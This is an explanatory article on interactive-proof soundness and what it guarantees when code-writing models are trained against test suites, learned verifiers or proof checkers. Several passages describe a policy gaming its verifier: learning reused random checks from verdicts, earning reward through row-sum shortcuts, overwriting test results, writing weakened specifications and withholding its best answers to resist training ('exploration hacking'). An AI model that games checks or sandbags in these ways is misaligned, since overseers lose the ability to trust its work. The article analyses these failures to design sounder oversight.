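# Interactive proof soundness and the supervision of code generators trained against a verifier

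## What do soundness and completeness promise, and what is the verifier when code models are trained?

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a far more powerful prover that it does not trust, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Theoretical computer scientists introduced the idea in 1985. If the claim is false, the chance that the verifier accepts it is provably below a stated number, whatever the prover does. Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, compares this to a cell phone monitoring a powerful and possibly malicious supercomputer.

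Language models that write code are now trained in a similar setup, with the model as the prover and an automatic check as the verifier. The model writes a program, the check accepts or rejects it, and training makes accepted programs more likely. The check is usually much simpler than the model, and it exists so that nobody has to trust the model. Whether soundness still limits cheating in this setup depends on exactly what soundness covers and what the training step does.

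### Completeness and soundness

Complexity theory represents each instance of a type of claim, such as "these two graphs have different structures", as a string of symbols x. The language L is the set of all x for which the claim is true, so proving a claim means showing that x belongs to L.

The verifier V is an algorithm that may toss coins and whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of x. The prover is any strategy at all for choosing the next message, given the conversation so far, and the definition puts no limit on the computation behind it. After some number of messages V outputs "accept" or "reject". In the form that Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, use, two conditions make this a proof system for L:

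- **Completeness.** There is a prover P such that, for every x in L, V accepts after talking with P with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- **Soundness.** For every x outside L and for every prover P*, V accepts after talking with P* with probability at most ε_s.

The completeness error ε_c and the soundness error ε_s must sum to less than 1. Otherwise, a verifier that ignored the conversation and accepted every input with probability p would qualify, since its errors would be 1 − p and p.

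Sources set different bounds on the two errors. *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2008) sets ε_c to 0 and ε_s to 1/2. The original definition, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985), requires both errors to shrink faster than 1/n^k for every k, where n is the length of the claim. The choice matters little because repeating the protocol reduces both errors.

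Completeness requires only one good prover, so it still holds if V rejects a true claim that some other prover argues badly. Soundness must hold against every prover, including one designed to fool V by someone who has studied its program. It must also hold for every false claim, not just on average. A verifier that rejects a billion false claims but always accepts one other has a soundness error of 1.

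The probability in the soundness condition comes only from V's own coin tosses. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the verifier therefore doesn't need to trust the machine it interacts with, or even know what that machine is, as long as it can trust the randomness of its coins.

An ordinary written proof is a special case of an interactive proof. For example, two graphs are isomorphic if some renaming of the vertices turns one into the other. To prove this, the prover sends the renaming and V checks it edge by edge. V tosses no coins, and both errors are zero. NP is the class of languages in which every true claim has a short certificate of this kind.

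Interaction adds nothing if the verifier is deterministic. As Goldreich explains, the prover can then predict every question, so it can write out the questions and its answers in advance as one long certificate. The extra power comes from questions the prover cannot predict, and it requires a nonzero soundness error, because proof systems with zero soundness error work only for languages in NP. With randomness, many rounds and a small error, interactive proofs reach all of PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

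Soundness is called statistical if the bound holds against provers with unlimited computing power, and computational if it holds only against provers with limited computing power. Thaler reserves the word "proof" for protocols with the stronger guarantee and calls the others "arguments". In an argument, convincing "proofs" of false claims exist, but finding one takes an enormous amount of computation, such as breaking a cryptosystem.

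### Private and public coins

In the 1985 definition, the verifier's coin tosses are private, and the prover sees only the verifier's messages. At the same conference, László Babai presented a different model, in which the verifier is called King Arthur and the prover Merlin. Arthur's messages consist only of his coin tosses, so Merlin sees every toss, and a deterministic referee then decides the winner from the whole exchange. According to Babai and Moran (1988), Babai wanted the smallest extension of NP that would include certain problems about groups of matrices, while Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff hoped to capture the widest possible class of efficiently checkable claims.

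Public coins are still unpredictable. Merlin, the prover, sees each toss only after it lands, when he can no longer change the claim or his earlier answers. Coins are fresh if the verifier draws them after the prover has committed to its claim. Both models need fresh coins, and Babai and Moran insist that the verifier must toss them.

Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) proved in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* that every language with a private-coin interactive proof also has a public-coin one, so the two models are equally powerful. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson note in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that the public-coin version needs at most two more messages.

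This is a statement about languages. It doesn't imply that a protocol designed to keep its coins secret would still work if they were published, and the protocol below would not.

### An example: proving that two graphs differ

The path 1–2–3–4 and the star in which vertex 1 joins vertices 2, 3 and 4 both have four vertices and three edges, but no renaming turns one into the other, because the star has a vertex with three neighbours and the path has none. That vertex is enough to prove it for this small pair, but large graphs can agree on every such simple count and still differ. Showing that one renaming fails proves almost nothing, because a graph with n vertices has n! renamings. When Goldreich wrote in 2008, nobody knew of a short certificate that would work for every pair.

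Goldreich and colleagues found a two-message interactive proof instead. The claim is that the graphs G₁ and G₂ are not isomorphic, and one round goes like this:

1. The verifier tosses a coin to pick σ, which is 1 or 2. It then shuffles the vertex names of G_σ at random and sends the shuffled graph H to the prover.
2. The prover replies with a number τ, its answer to the question of which graph H came from.
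3. The verifier accepts if τ = σ and rejects otherwise.

If the claim is true, H is isomorphic to exactly one of the two graphs. A prover with unlimited computing power can find out which, so it always answers correctly and the completeness error is 0.

Now suppose the claim is false and the graphs are isomorphic. Then as many shuffles turn G₁ into H as turn G₂ into H, so the probability that σ = 1 given H is still 1/2. Because H contains no information about σ, the prover's τ matches σ at most half the time, whatever rule it uses to pick τ and however much computing power it has. The soundness error is therefore 1/2.

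Goldreich makes the same point with a taste test. Athena claims that nectar tastes worse from silver-coated jars than from gold-decorated ones, and Zeus doubts it. He sends her a hundred glasses, each from a jar picked at random, and she correctly names the kind of jar each came from.

The hundred glasses are there because one would prove little. An error of 1/2 is useless alone, but the verifier can run the round k times with new coins each time and accept only if the prover answers correctly in all of them. Against a false claim the prover's chance is then at most

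1/2 × 1/2 × … × 1/2 = 2^−k.

Twenty rounds bring the chance that a cheating prover convinces the verifier below one in a million, and a hundred bring it below one in 10^30. The verifier's work grows only in proportion to the number of rounds, k. In the version by Goldreich and colleagues, the verifier sends all the shuffled graphs in a single message, and the bound is the same.

This arithmetic depends on two conditions. First, each round needs fresh random coins. A verifier that reused the same σ and shuffle would get the same answer, so its error would stay at 1/2 however many rounds it ran. Second, the completeness error has to be zero or close to it. If an honest prover fails one round in ten, a verifier that requires success in all of twenty independent rounds rejects a true claim about 88% of the time. A verifier with both soundness and completeness errors has to set a threshold instead,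 for instance by taking a majority vote over the rounds when both errors are below 1/2.

The protocol's soundness depends on keeping σ secret from the prover. If the prover could read σ, it would send σ back to the verifier and win every round, whether or not the graphs differ. The soundness error would rise from 1/2 to 1, and repetition would not reduce it, since 1^k = 1.

### One step of training on verifiable rewards

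A language model that writes code assigns a probability to every possible output for a given task, and in reinforcement learning such a model is called a policy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adjusts the policy using rewards from an automatic check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in such checks, traces the term to Tülu 3, a recipe for the later stages of training a language model. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which combined the approach with the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then made it popular.

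For code, one step runs as follows. The trainer gives the policy a programming task, and the policy samples a group of G programs, y₁ to y_G. The verifier checks each program and returns a reward r_i, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. GRPO then computes an advantage for each program by comparing its reward with those of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + δ)

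Here std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An update to the model's parameters then raises the probability of programs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Training repeats this step on other tasks with the updated policy.

Suppose the verifier accepts two programs in a group of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier had accepted only one of the eight, that program would have received about +2.65. In general, if the verifier accepts a share p of the group, each accepted program has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), ignoring δ, so the update pushes harder towards each accepted program when acceptance is rarer.

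If the verifier gives all eight programs the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task. Gupta and Joshi report that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Among the variants of the algorithm they describe, DAPO filters out these groups and Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation. In all of them, the only information the advantage carries about whether a program works comes from the verdicts r_i.

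### Three verifiers for code

Most of the checks that supply r_i for code belong to one of three types. They differ in what they look at.

A **test suite** runs the program on a list of inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It accepts if every test passes.

A **learned code verifier** is a model trained on the results of running code to predict whether a program or patch is correct.

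A **proof checker** requires the policy to submit a proof along with its program. The proof must show that the program meets the task's formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do on every permitted input. The checker goes through the proof step by step and accepts it only if each step follows the rules of the logic. Lean is a widely used example.

Gupta and Joshi class Lean and unit tests together as "execution-based" checkers because both run what the model submits. Separating them makes more sense for the question of soundness, because a passing test suite is evidence about the inputs in the suite, whereas a valid proof covers every input the specification permits.

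### The training loop as a proof system

Hammond and Adam-Day make the correspondence with interactive proofs explicit. In their running example a powerful but inscrutable AI system writes code for challenging tasks, and a weaker, trusted system, which could not solve the tasks itself, has to decide whether the code does what the task demands. The input to this decision is a pair, the specification together with the code. Carried over to RLVR, the two pictures line up like this:

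| Interactive proof | Training loop for code |
|---|---|
| Claim x | A specification and a program, read together as "this program satisfies this specification" |
| Language L | All pairs in which the program does satisfy the specification |
| Prover | The policy |
| Prover's messages | The program, plus a formal proof if the verifier is a proof checker |
| Verifier | Test suite, learned code verifier or proof checker |
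| Acceptance | A reward of 1 |
| Completeness error | The highest chance of rejecting a correct program from an honest prover |
| Soundness error | The highest chance of accepting an incorrect program, over all specifications, programs and provers |

The interactive proof model fits code training well but not perfectly. In the graph example, the claim is fixed before the conversation begins. A policy determines part of its own claim by choosing the program, and it can choose a wrong program that happens to be easy to defend. Soundness as defined above covers this case because it applies to every false claim, but a verifier whose bound held only for typical false claims would be vulnerable.

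Membership in the language L can also be unclear. Formally, it is yes or no, but many programming tasks are described in a few sentences of English that rely on unstated knowledge of the world. Hammond and Adam-Day assume tasks of this kind, which nobody can practically convert into specifications for standard formal verification tools. For some pairs of specification and program, there may be no fact about whether the program satisfies the specification, and so no fact about whether the verifier erred.

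The claim also differs in type from those that practical proof systems usually handle. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) separates two problems. In verifiable computation, the verifier supplies a program and checks whether the prover ran it faithfully. In program verification, the question is whether the program itself is correct, which requires comparing it with a higher-level specification. Thaler's example of the phone and supercomputer is verifiable computation. Training a code model is a program verification problem, because anyone can run the model's program and what needs checking is whether it does what it is supposed to do.

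The largest gap is between the errors people measure and the error the theorem bounds. Gupta and Joshi define a verifier's false positive rate as the probability that it rewards an incorrect response. This rate is an average, so it depends on which incorrect responses are included. A verifier might have a false positive rate of 0.1% on the wrong programs that an untrained policy writes. If all the wrong programs it accepts share a trick that works every time, its soundness error is still 1.

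Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish a verifier's average performance from its worst-case performance. A verifier that does well on average over unseen pairs of specification and code may still accept bad code from a prover that exploits its weaknesses. A verifier built to minimise its worst-case error should have a low chance of being fooled by any code. They add that average performance is by far the more common objective in machine learning.

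An RLVR run starts with a policy whose wrong programs are ordinary mistakes, then updates it many times to make the verifier more likely to accept its programs. After this training, is there still a limit on the verifier's errors, and if so, is it the limit measured at the start?

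## Does soundness survive when the prover is trained on the verifier's scores?

Soundness survives training if the verifier has a proven soundness bound and the training run meets the conditions of the proof. The bound covers every prover, including the highest-scoring one, so it still holds when the prover is a policy that the trainer selected for its high scores.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method on this fact. The models give an answer and then prove it to a fixed, hand-written verifier, and the training algorithm has the verifier's complete code. Access to the code does not weaken soundness, which already covers provers designed using that code. According to Amit and colleagues, RLVR implements one of their algorithms with an added penalty for drifting from the starting model.

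Soundness still applies to each check because the verifier tosses the coins for that check only after the policy has committed to a program. The verifier is fixed before training, and the policy may depend on the verifier's code and on every verdict so far. Whatever the policy has learned from those verdicts, it is a particular strategy when it commits, so a false claim passes with probability at most ε_s. The next update produces a different strategy, and the same limit applies to it.

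A measured false positive rate doesn't carry over in this way, because each update replaces the policy whose wrong programs it describes.

### What a high reward implies

Let q be the probability that the policy's output is correct, taken over the training tasks and the policy's own sampling. Let R be the average reward, which is the probability that the verifier accepts. Acceptances come from correct and incorrect outputs:

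R = q × Pr(accept, given correct) + (1 − q) × Pr(accept, given incorrect)

The first conditional probability is at most 1. The second is at most ε_s, because every incorrect output is a false claim and soundness limits each of them separately. Therefore

R ≤ q + (1 − q)ε_s,

and solving for q gives

q ≥ (R − ε_s) / (1 − ε_s).

Suppose the average reward is 0.9 and ε_s is 1/3, so the verifier may accept up to a third of false claims. Then q is at least (0.9 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.85. In the worst case allowed by the bound, 85 of every 100 outputs are correct, and the verifier accepts all of them along with 5 of the 15 wrong ones. Only one in 18 accepted programs is then wrong.

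Amit and colleagues give a simpler but looser bound, q ≥ R − ε_s, which gives only 0.57 in this example. It is looser because it subtracts the full ε_s, although the verifier can falsely accept only wrong outputs, which are a share 1 − q of the total.

The tighter formula also works with a measured false positive rate in place of ε_s, as long as the rate is measured on wrong outputs from the same policy that earned the reward. If the verifier accepts 80% of those outputs, a reward of 0.9 guarantees only q ≥ (0.9 − 0.8)/0.2 = 0.5, and as many as 40 of every 90 rewarded programs may be wrong. A developer who still relied on a rate of 0.1% measured before training would conclude from the same reward that about 90% of the outputs are correct. The developer couldn't detect this mistake from the reward curve, which looks the same in both cases. If ε_s is known only to be at most 1, the inequality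 reduces to R ≤ 1, which is true of any policy.

The bound applies to the policy's outputs as a whole, so when the reward is low, most of the *accepted* outputs can still be wrong. If a policy is correct 1% of the time and the verifier has an ε_s of 1/3, the verifier may accept a third of the policy's wrong programs. About 97% of the rewards then go to wrong programs. This could easily happen at the start of a training run, which raises the question of whether training would make such a policy correct more often.

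### When honesty pays

On average, a correct answer from an honest prover earns a reward of at least 1 − ε_c, by completeness. A false claim earns at most ε_s, by soundness. Honesty therefore pays better by at least

(1 − ε_c) − ε_s = 1 − ε_c − ε_s.

This gap is positive exactly when ε_c + ε_s < 1, which the definition of a proof system already requires. The gap also measures how much signal a noisy reward carries. With ε_c = 0.1 and ε_s = 1/3, an honest correct answer earns at least 0.9 and a false one at most 1/3.

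Suppose again that the policy is right 1% of the time, and that the verifier accepts every correct program and exactly a third of the wrong ones. An idealised trainer reweights the outputs in proportion to how often the verifier accepts them. Each round triples the odds of a correct program, from 1:99 to 3:99, then to 9:99. After five rounds the odds are 243:99, and the policy is right about 71% of the time. So training can succeed even though nearly all the early rewards go to wrong programs, because a correct program is three times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one.

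That calculation assumed that the policy already wrote some correct programs and that the verifier accepted them. Completeness guarantees only that *some* honest prover exists whose correct claims the verifier accepts. The policy may be nothing like that prover, so neither assumption follows from completeness.

An experiment by Amit and colleagues shows that a model's ability to give correct answers can differ greatly from its ability to prove them. A small transformer with 6.3 million parameters computes the greatest common divisor y of two integers x₁ and x₂, each at most 10,000. As proof, it supplies two integers a and b such that a·x₁ + b·x₂ = y. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6, and −1 and 1 serve as the proof because −12 + 18 = 6. Any number that divides both x₁ and x₂ must also divide a·x₁ + b·x₂, so no common divisor can be larger than y. If y also divides both integers, it is their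 greatest common divisor, so a verifier that checks both conditions has zero soundness error.

| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model still gave a correct answer without a valid proof on about a fifth of the test pairs, and received no reward for these answers. If the verifier's soundness error is above zero, a correct answer with a flawed proof could even receive less reward than a wrong answer with a convincing one. The reward gap therefore protects honesty only if the policy also writes competent proofs.

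Reinforcement learning was also slow, taking four million iterations against 100,000 for training on examples of accepted proofs. Amit and colleagues prove that each of its updates follows, on average, the gradient of the acceptance probability. Training therefore moves the policy towards whatever the verifier accepts, but the proof doesn't establish that the policy ends up honest. Their convergence theorem covers only training on examples, and it relies on assumptions, such as concavity, that don't hold for neural networks in general. They leave convergence under reinforcement learning open. They also require that the verifier accept some of the starting model's outputs. If it accepts one output in a million and each group contains eight, almost every group consists entirely of rejections, from which the policy learns nothing. Amit and colleagues avoid this problem by training on examples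 first.

The policy itself could also obstruct training. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes "exploration hacking", in which a model deliberately withholds its best answers so that training doesn't change its behaviour. Training could then fail to reach a good policy even if every policy with the highest possible reward were safe. Whether this happens in practice is an open question, according to AISI. The soundness bound would still hold, because withholding answers lowers the reward R but doesn't make it easier for a false claim to pass.

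### Many attempts

Soundness limits the error of a single check, and a training run contains a great many checks. With groups of eight programs, 125,000 groups make a million attempts. If all N attempts are false claims and the verifier tosses new coins for each, the chance that at least one gets through can be as high as

1 − (1 − ε_s)^N.

Twenty rounds of the protocol for non-isomorphic graphs give an ε_s of 2^−20. Over a million attempts, the chance of at least one false acceptance is then about 61%. Forty rounds give an ε_s of 2^−40, which lowers that chance to about one in a million. When the chance is small, it is close to N × ε_s for N attempts, so keeping it the same over a thousand times as many attempts takes only about ten more rounds.

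A single false acceptance hardly matters in training. The update makes the accepted program more likely, but the next time the policy submits it, the verifier tosses new coins and almost certainly rejects it. If an accepted program is instead deployed on a bank's servers, one false acceptance may be enough for a cheating prover to succeed.

Retries do much more damage when ε_s is large. If an agent may resubmit until the verifier accepts, an error of 1/3 per check can become a 98% chance of success within ten attempts. The formula for q must then use the error of the whole session instead of the error of one check.

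A verifier can also control its total error over a series of checks on one claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) does this with a running score that starts at 1. If each check passes a false claim with probability at most 1/2, every pass doubles the score, and one failure ends the review with a rejection. The expected score for a false claim never rises, so the probability that the score ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however the prover adapts its answers. Ten passes bring the score to 1,024, so a verifier that requires ten passes accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/1,024. The claim must stay the same throughout, because revising it starts a new review, with a new chance of up to δ that a false claim is accepted.

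The verifier can't count retries that the prover makes in private. Cryptographers often remove the interaction from a protocol with the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which the prover computes the verifier's coins itself by hashing its own messages. It can then vary a message privately until it gets favourable coins. Ghoshal and Tessaro note that guarantees carried over from the interactive protocol are often too weak for this setting. They analyse a stronger notion, state-restoration soundness, which lets the prover rewind the verifier to an earlier point and try again. A coding agent that can run the verifier privately before it submits has a similar advantage, so N has to include those private runs.

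### Fresh and reused coins

All of these calculations assumed new coins for every check. A small example from matrix multiplication shows what happens without them.

The prover claims that AB = C, where all three are n × n matrices. Multiplying A by B in the usual way takes about n³ operations. Freivalds' check, which Zhang and colleagues mention as a randomised test that can supply a guarantee of the kind they need, takes only about n²:

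1. The verifier picks a vector r at random, with each of its n entries either 0 or 1.
2. It computes Br and then A(Br), and separately Cr.
3. It accepts if A(Br) = Cr.

If AB = C, the two results always agree. Otherwise AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Flipping the jth entry of r between 0 and 1 changes the ith entry of (AB − C)r by d or −d, so that entry can't be zero both before and after the flip. This flip pairs up all the possible vectors r, and the verifier accepts for at most one vector in each pair. The soundness error is therefore at most 1/2, and k independently chosen vectors reduce this bound to 2^−k.

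Now let A and B both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that the correct product is also the identity. The prover claims instead that C is the swap matrix, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which exchanges the two entries of any vector. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | reject |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | reject |
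| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | accept |

A verifier that draws r afresh for each check accepts the swap matrix half the time. If it instead draws (1, 1) once and reuses it, Cr is always the list of C's row sums, so the verifier accepts any matrix whose rows each sum to 1, including the swap matrix. Its soundness error is then 1, and repeating the check doesn't reduce it.

A policy can learn this from scores without seeing r. With fresh coins, the identity earns an average reward of 1 and the swap matrix earns 1/2. With r fixed at (1, 1), both earn 1, so training does not favor the right answer. Over many tasks with larger matrices, the policy earns a reward whenever the row sums are right. Row sums are much easier to get right than the whole product, because computing A(Br) with r set to all ones takes only about n² operations. A policy can therefore learn to earn full reward by getting the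 row sums right without computing the product.

If the verifier reuses r, the prover can learn it from the verdicts, even if r is kept secret. Suppose the prover submits the identity matrix with its top-left entry changed from 1 to 2. Then Cr = (2r₁, r₂), which equals (r₁, r₂) only if r₁ = 0, so the verdict reveals r₁. A similar change to the bottom-right entry reveals r₂, and for n × n matrices, n verdicts reveal all of r. The same problem arises with proofs that only the holder of a secret key can check. As Quach, Rothblum and Wichs (2019) explain in *Reusable designated verifier NIZKs for all NP from CDH*, some of these schemes are sound for only a single proof. Each verdict depends on the key, so a malicious prover may learn about the key by submitting many proofs and seeing which ones pass. A policy in training receives thousands of verdicts, and its updates accumulate whatever they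 reveal, so it doesn't need to plan an attack.

Soundness means that for every prover, most of the verifier's coin tosses expose the prover's false claims. Reusing coin tosses would be safe only if a single set of them exposed every false claim by every prover. No choice of r in the example does that, since each one lets some wrong matrix through. A test suite with fixed inputs is in a similar position, because every run reuses the inputs somebody chose when writing the tests.

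### What the argument assumes

A trained policy counts as "one more prover" only under certain conditions:

- **The claim that the verifier checks is the claim that people meant.** A greatest common divisor leaves no room for doubt, but a program's specification may. If the model also writes the formal specification, the verified program certifies only what the model chose to state, as *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out. Studies that it cites found weakened specifications in practice. In such a case the bound on q still holds, but q is then the probability of meeting the weakened specification.

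- **The coins are fresh.** They have to be independent of the policy at the time of each check, and therefore of everything that earlier verdicts could have taught it. Amit and colleagues state the requirement as the prover not knowing the verifier's queries in advance.

- **The bound is a worst-case bound.** Amit and colleagues have in mind a verifier simple enough for a person to prove its soundness error small by analysing its specification. For a learned verifier, there is usually only an average over some set of examples. Zhang and colleagues point to language models used as judges, which agree well with human preferences overall but favour answers for their position, their length or the judge's own authorship. A prover could exploit such biases. They would admit a model as a checker only if its chance of passing a false claim had a bound for every prover strategy.

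- **The prover cannot touch the verifier.** In the definition, the prover can influence the verifier only by sending it messages. Amit and colleagues picture the verifier as a simple algorithm in a trustworthy environment. Verifiers for code often have to run what the policy wrote, and a program that overwrites its own test results while running has stepped outside the definition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

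- **The prover is no stronger than the proof allows.** Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, design protocols for supervising AI models, some with statistical soundness and some with computational soundness. Settling for the weaker guarantee can save a lot of interaction: one of their computationally sound protocols needs only a constant number of rounds, while in the statistically sound ones the number grows with the depth of the computation. The price is a bound that may fail completely against a stronger prover. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020), in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?*, study protocols in which no polynomial-time attacker has a realistic chance and an unlimited one succeeds almost always. In their simplest example, the attacker has to reverse a function that is easy to compute and hard to invert. A language model has limited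 computing power, so computational soundness does cover it, unless the problem that the proof assumes to be hard turns out to be easy.

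## Which claims about code can a weak verifier check with a proven soundness bound?

No verifier can check the correctness of programs in general. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what a program computes, such as "sorts any list correctly", then no algorithm can decide it for every program. For any program Q and input w, one can write a program T that runs Q on w, discards the result and then sorts its own input. T is a correct sorting program exactly if Q halts on w. An algorithm that recognised correct sorting programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

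Even with an arbitrarily powerful prover, a polynomial-time verifier can't check the correctness of programs in general. An algorithm can compute the verifier's highest possible chance of accepting a claim by going through every conversation, picking the prover's best message at each turn and averaging over the verifier's coin flips. This takes an enormous amount of time but only polynomial memory, so every type of claim that has an interactive proof can be decided by an algorithm. No algorithm can decide correctness for all programs. Particular programs can still have correctness proofs that a proof checker can verify, although in any one sound logic some correct programs have no proof.

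Whether a program is correct becomes decidable once its input size and running time are bounded. If a program takes n-bit inputs and always stops within a set number of steps, a compiler can turn it into a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. The program can then be defined as correct if its circuit agrees with a trusted reference circuit on all 2^n inputs. Testing every input is impractical even for modest n, since 64-bit inputs would take about 585 years at a billion per second.

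Circuit equivalence is coNP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class coNP. Every false claim in this class has a short refutation, which for circuit equivalence is a single input on which the circuits differ. Nobody knows a way to give every true equivalence a short certificate, and none exists unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

By interacting with a prover, a weak verifier can check that two circuits agree on every input, with a proven bound on its error. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found the method, and Adi Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE, which means that interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier exist for exactly the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory. These problems include all of coNP, and therefore circuit equivalence.

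### Sumcheck on a tiny equivalence claim

The core of the method is the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a sum of exponentially many terms without adding them up. Suppose the prover claims that the circuits x₁·x₂ and x₁ agree on all Boolean inputs. They don't, because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 one gives 0 and the other gives 1. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁x₂ − x₁)².

f is 1 on Boolean inputs where the circuits disagree and 0 on those where they agree, so its sum over the four inputs equals the number of disagreements. Squaring stops differences of +1 and −1 from cancelling. The true sum is 1, but the prover claims it is 0.

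All arithmetic is modulo 101, so the only numbers are 0 to 100. Because 101 is prime, two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two of these 101 points. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover sends a polynomial s₁(X) of degree at most 2, which it claims equals f(X, 0) + f(X, 1).
2. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) equals the claimed sum. It then draws r₁ at random from 0 to 100 and sends it to the prover.
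3. The prover sends s₂(X), again of degree at most 2, which it claims equals f(r₁, X).
4. The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = s₁(r₁). It draws r₂ at random, computes f(r₁, r₂) itself and accepts if s₂(r₂) has that value.

The honest s₁ is X², but its values at 0 and 1 sum to 1, so sending it would reveal that the claim is false. The cheating prover has to send a different polynomial, and its best choice is one that agrees with X² at two points, such as 2X² − 2X. This polynomial is 0 at both 0 and 1, so its values have the claimed sum, and it equals X² at 0 and 2. If r₁ is 0 or 2, the prover can answer honestly from then on, and the verifier accepts.

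Suppose instead that r₁ = 5. Then s₁(5) is 40, while the true value is 25. The honest second polynomial, 25(X − 1)², has values at 0 and 1 that sum to 25, so the prover has to lie again. It can send 10X² − 20X + 25, whose values at 0 and 1 sum to the required 40, but this matches the honest polynomial only at 0 and 2. With r₂ = 7, the prover's polynomial gives 72 and f(5, 7) is 92, so the verifier rejects.

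The prover has at most two lucky values of r₁ and, failing those, at most two lucky values of r₂. Its chance of success is therefore at most

2/101 + 2/101 = 4/101,

or just under 4%, however much computing power it has. A larger prime makes this smaller. With n variables, degree at most d in each and a prime p, the bound is nd/p. For 64 variables, degree 2 and the prime 2^127 − 1, that is about 2^−120. The prime also has to exceed the number of inputs, since otherwise a large count of disagreements could wrap around to 0.

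If two circuits with 64 input bits disagree on only one of the 2^64 inputs, random testing will almost never find it. In sumcheck, a single disagreement makes the claimed sum false, which forces the prover to send a wrong polynomial. A wrong polynomial of low degree differs from the correct one at nearly every point, so the verifier can catch it by evaluating f at random points that aren't Boolean inputs, such as (5, 7). This requires a formula for f in which AND becomes multiplication, NOT a becomes 1 − a, and a OR b becomes a + b − ab.

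The prover must send its polynomial before it learns r₁. If it knew that r₁ would be 5, it could send X² + 45X + 78. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 101, which is 0 modulo 101, and its value at 5 is 25, the correct value. The prover could then answer honestly in the next round, and the verifier would accept every time.

### What it costs to be an honest prover

Soundness holds against any prover, but completeness requires a prover that can produce the honest messages. For 64 variables, computing the first honest polynomial directly means summing f over the 2^63 settings of the remaining variables, which is impractical for an ordinary computer or a language model.

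A better protocol is unlikely to let an honest prover for circuit equivalence run in polynomial time. If one did, the verifier could run the prover itself and decide equivalence without help. By the same argument, an honest prover can be efficient only for claims that an efficient algorithm could already decide.

Doubly-efficient interactive proofs reduce the verifier's work to nearly linear time, while the honest prover runs in polynomial time and soundness holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum built such proofs in *Delegating Computation* (2008). They arrange the computation as a layered circuit and encode each layer's values as a polynomial. The prover's claim about the output becomes a claim about the top polynomial's value at a random point. The sumcheck protocol then reduces this to a claim about a random point one layer down, and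 the process repeats until only a claim about the input remains, which the verifier can check alone. Each sum runs over the gates of a layer instead of over all possible inputs, so the prover's work stays polynomial in the size of the circuit.

As Chen and colleagues state the theorem, a circuit with S gates, depth D and an input of length n has a proof with soundness error 2^−σ, for any σ the verifier chooses. The verifier's running time is proportional to σ × (n + D × a power of log S). The verifier can therefore quickly check a wide, shallow computation with billions of gates. The theorem applies only to circuits with a regular structure that a machine with very little memory can generate. Amit and colleagues also cite a later result by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum that gives proofs with a constant number of rounds for any computation that takes polynomial time and sublinear memory.

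For code, the natural claim of this type is "this program, run on this input, returns y". A developer could use such a proof to confirm that a program passed a million tests without running them, though the proof would not show that those were the right tests. The theorem also applies to the brute-force computation that compares two circuits on all 2^n inputs. That computation is exponentially large but shallow, so the verifier's work stays polynomial, while the prover must do exponential work. Even for ordinary programs, Woodcock and colleagues found in 2022 that working systems were limited to smaller executions, mainly because proving took so much computation.

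### Checking one output at a time

A verifier can also give up on the whole program and check each output as it appears. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced this idea, program checking, in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). A program checker receives a program P, an input x and the output P(x), and it may run P on further inputs of its choice. It has to meet two conditions:

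- If P is correct on every input, the checker almost certainly passes the output.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker almost certainly reports a bug, whatever P does on other inputs.

If P is right on x but wrong somewhere else, the checker may return either verdict. Blum and Kannan also require the checker to do less work of its own than any known program for the problem, so that it can't recompute the answer itself.

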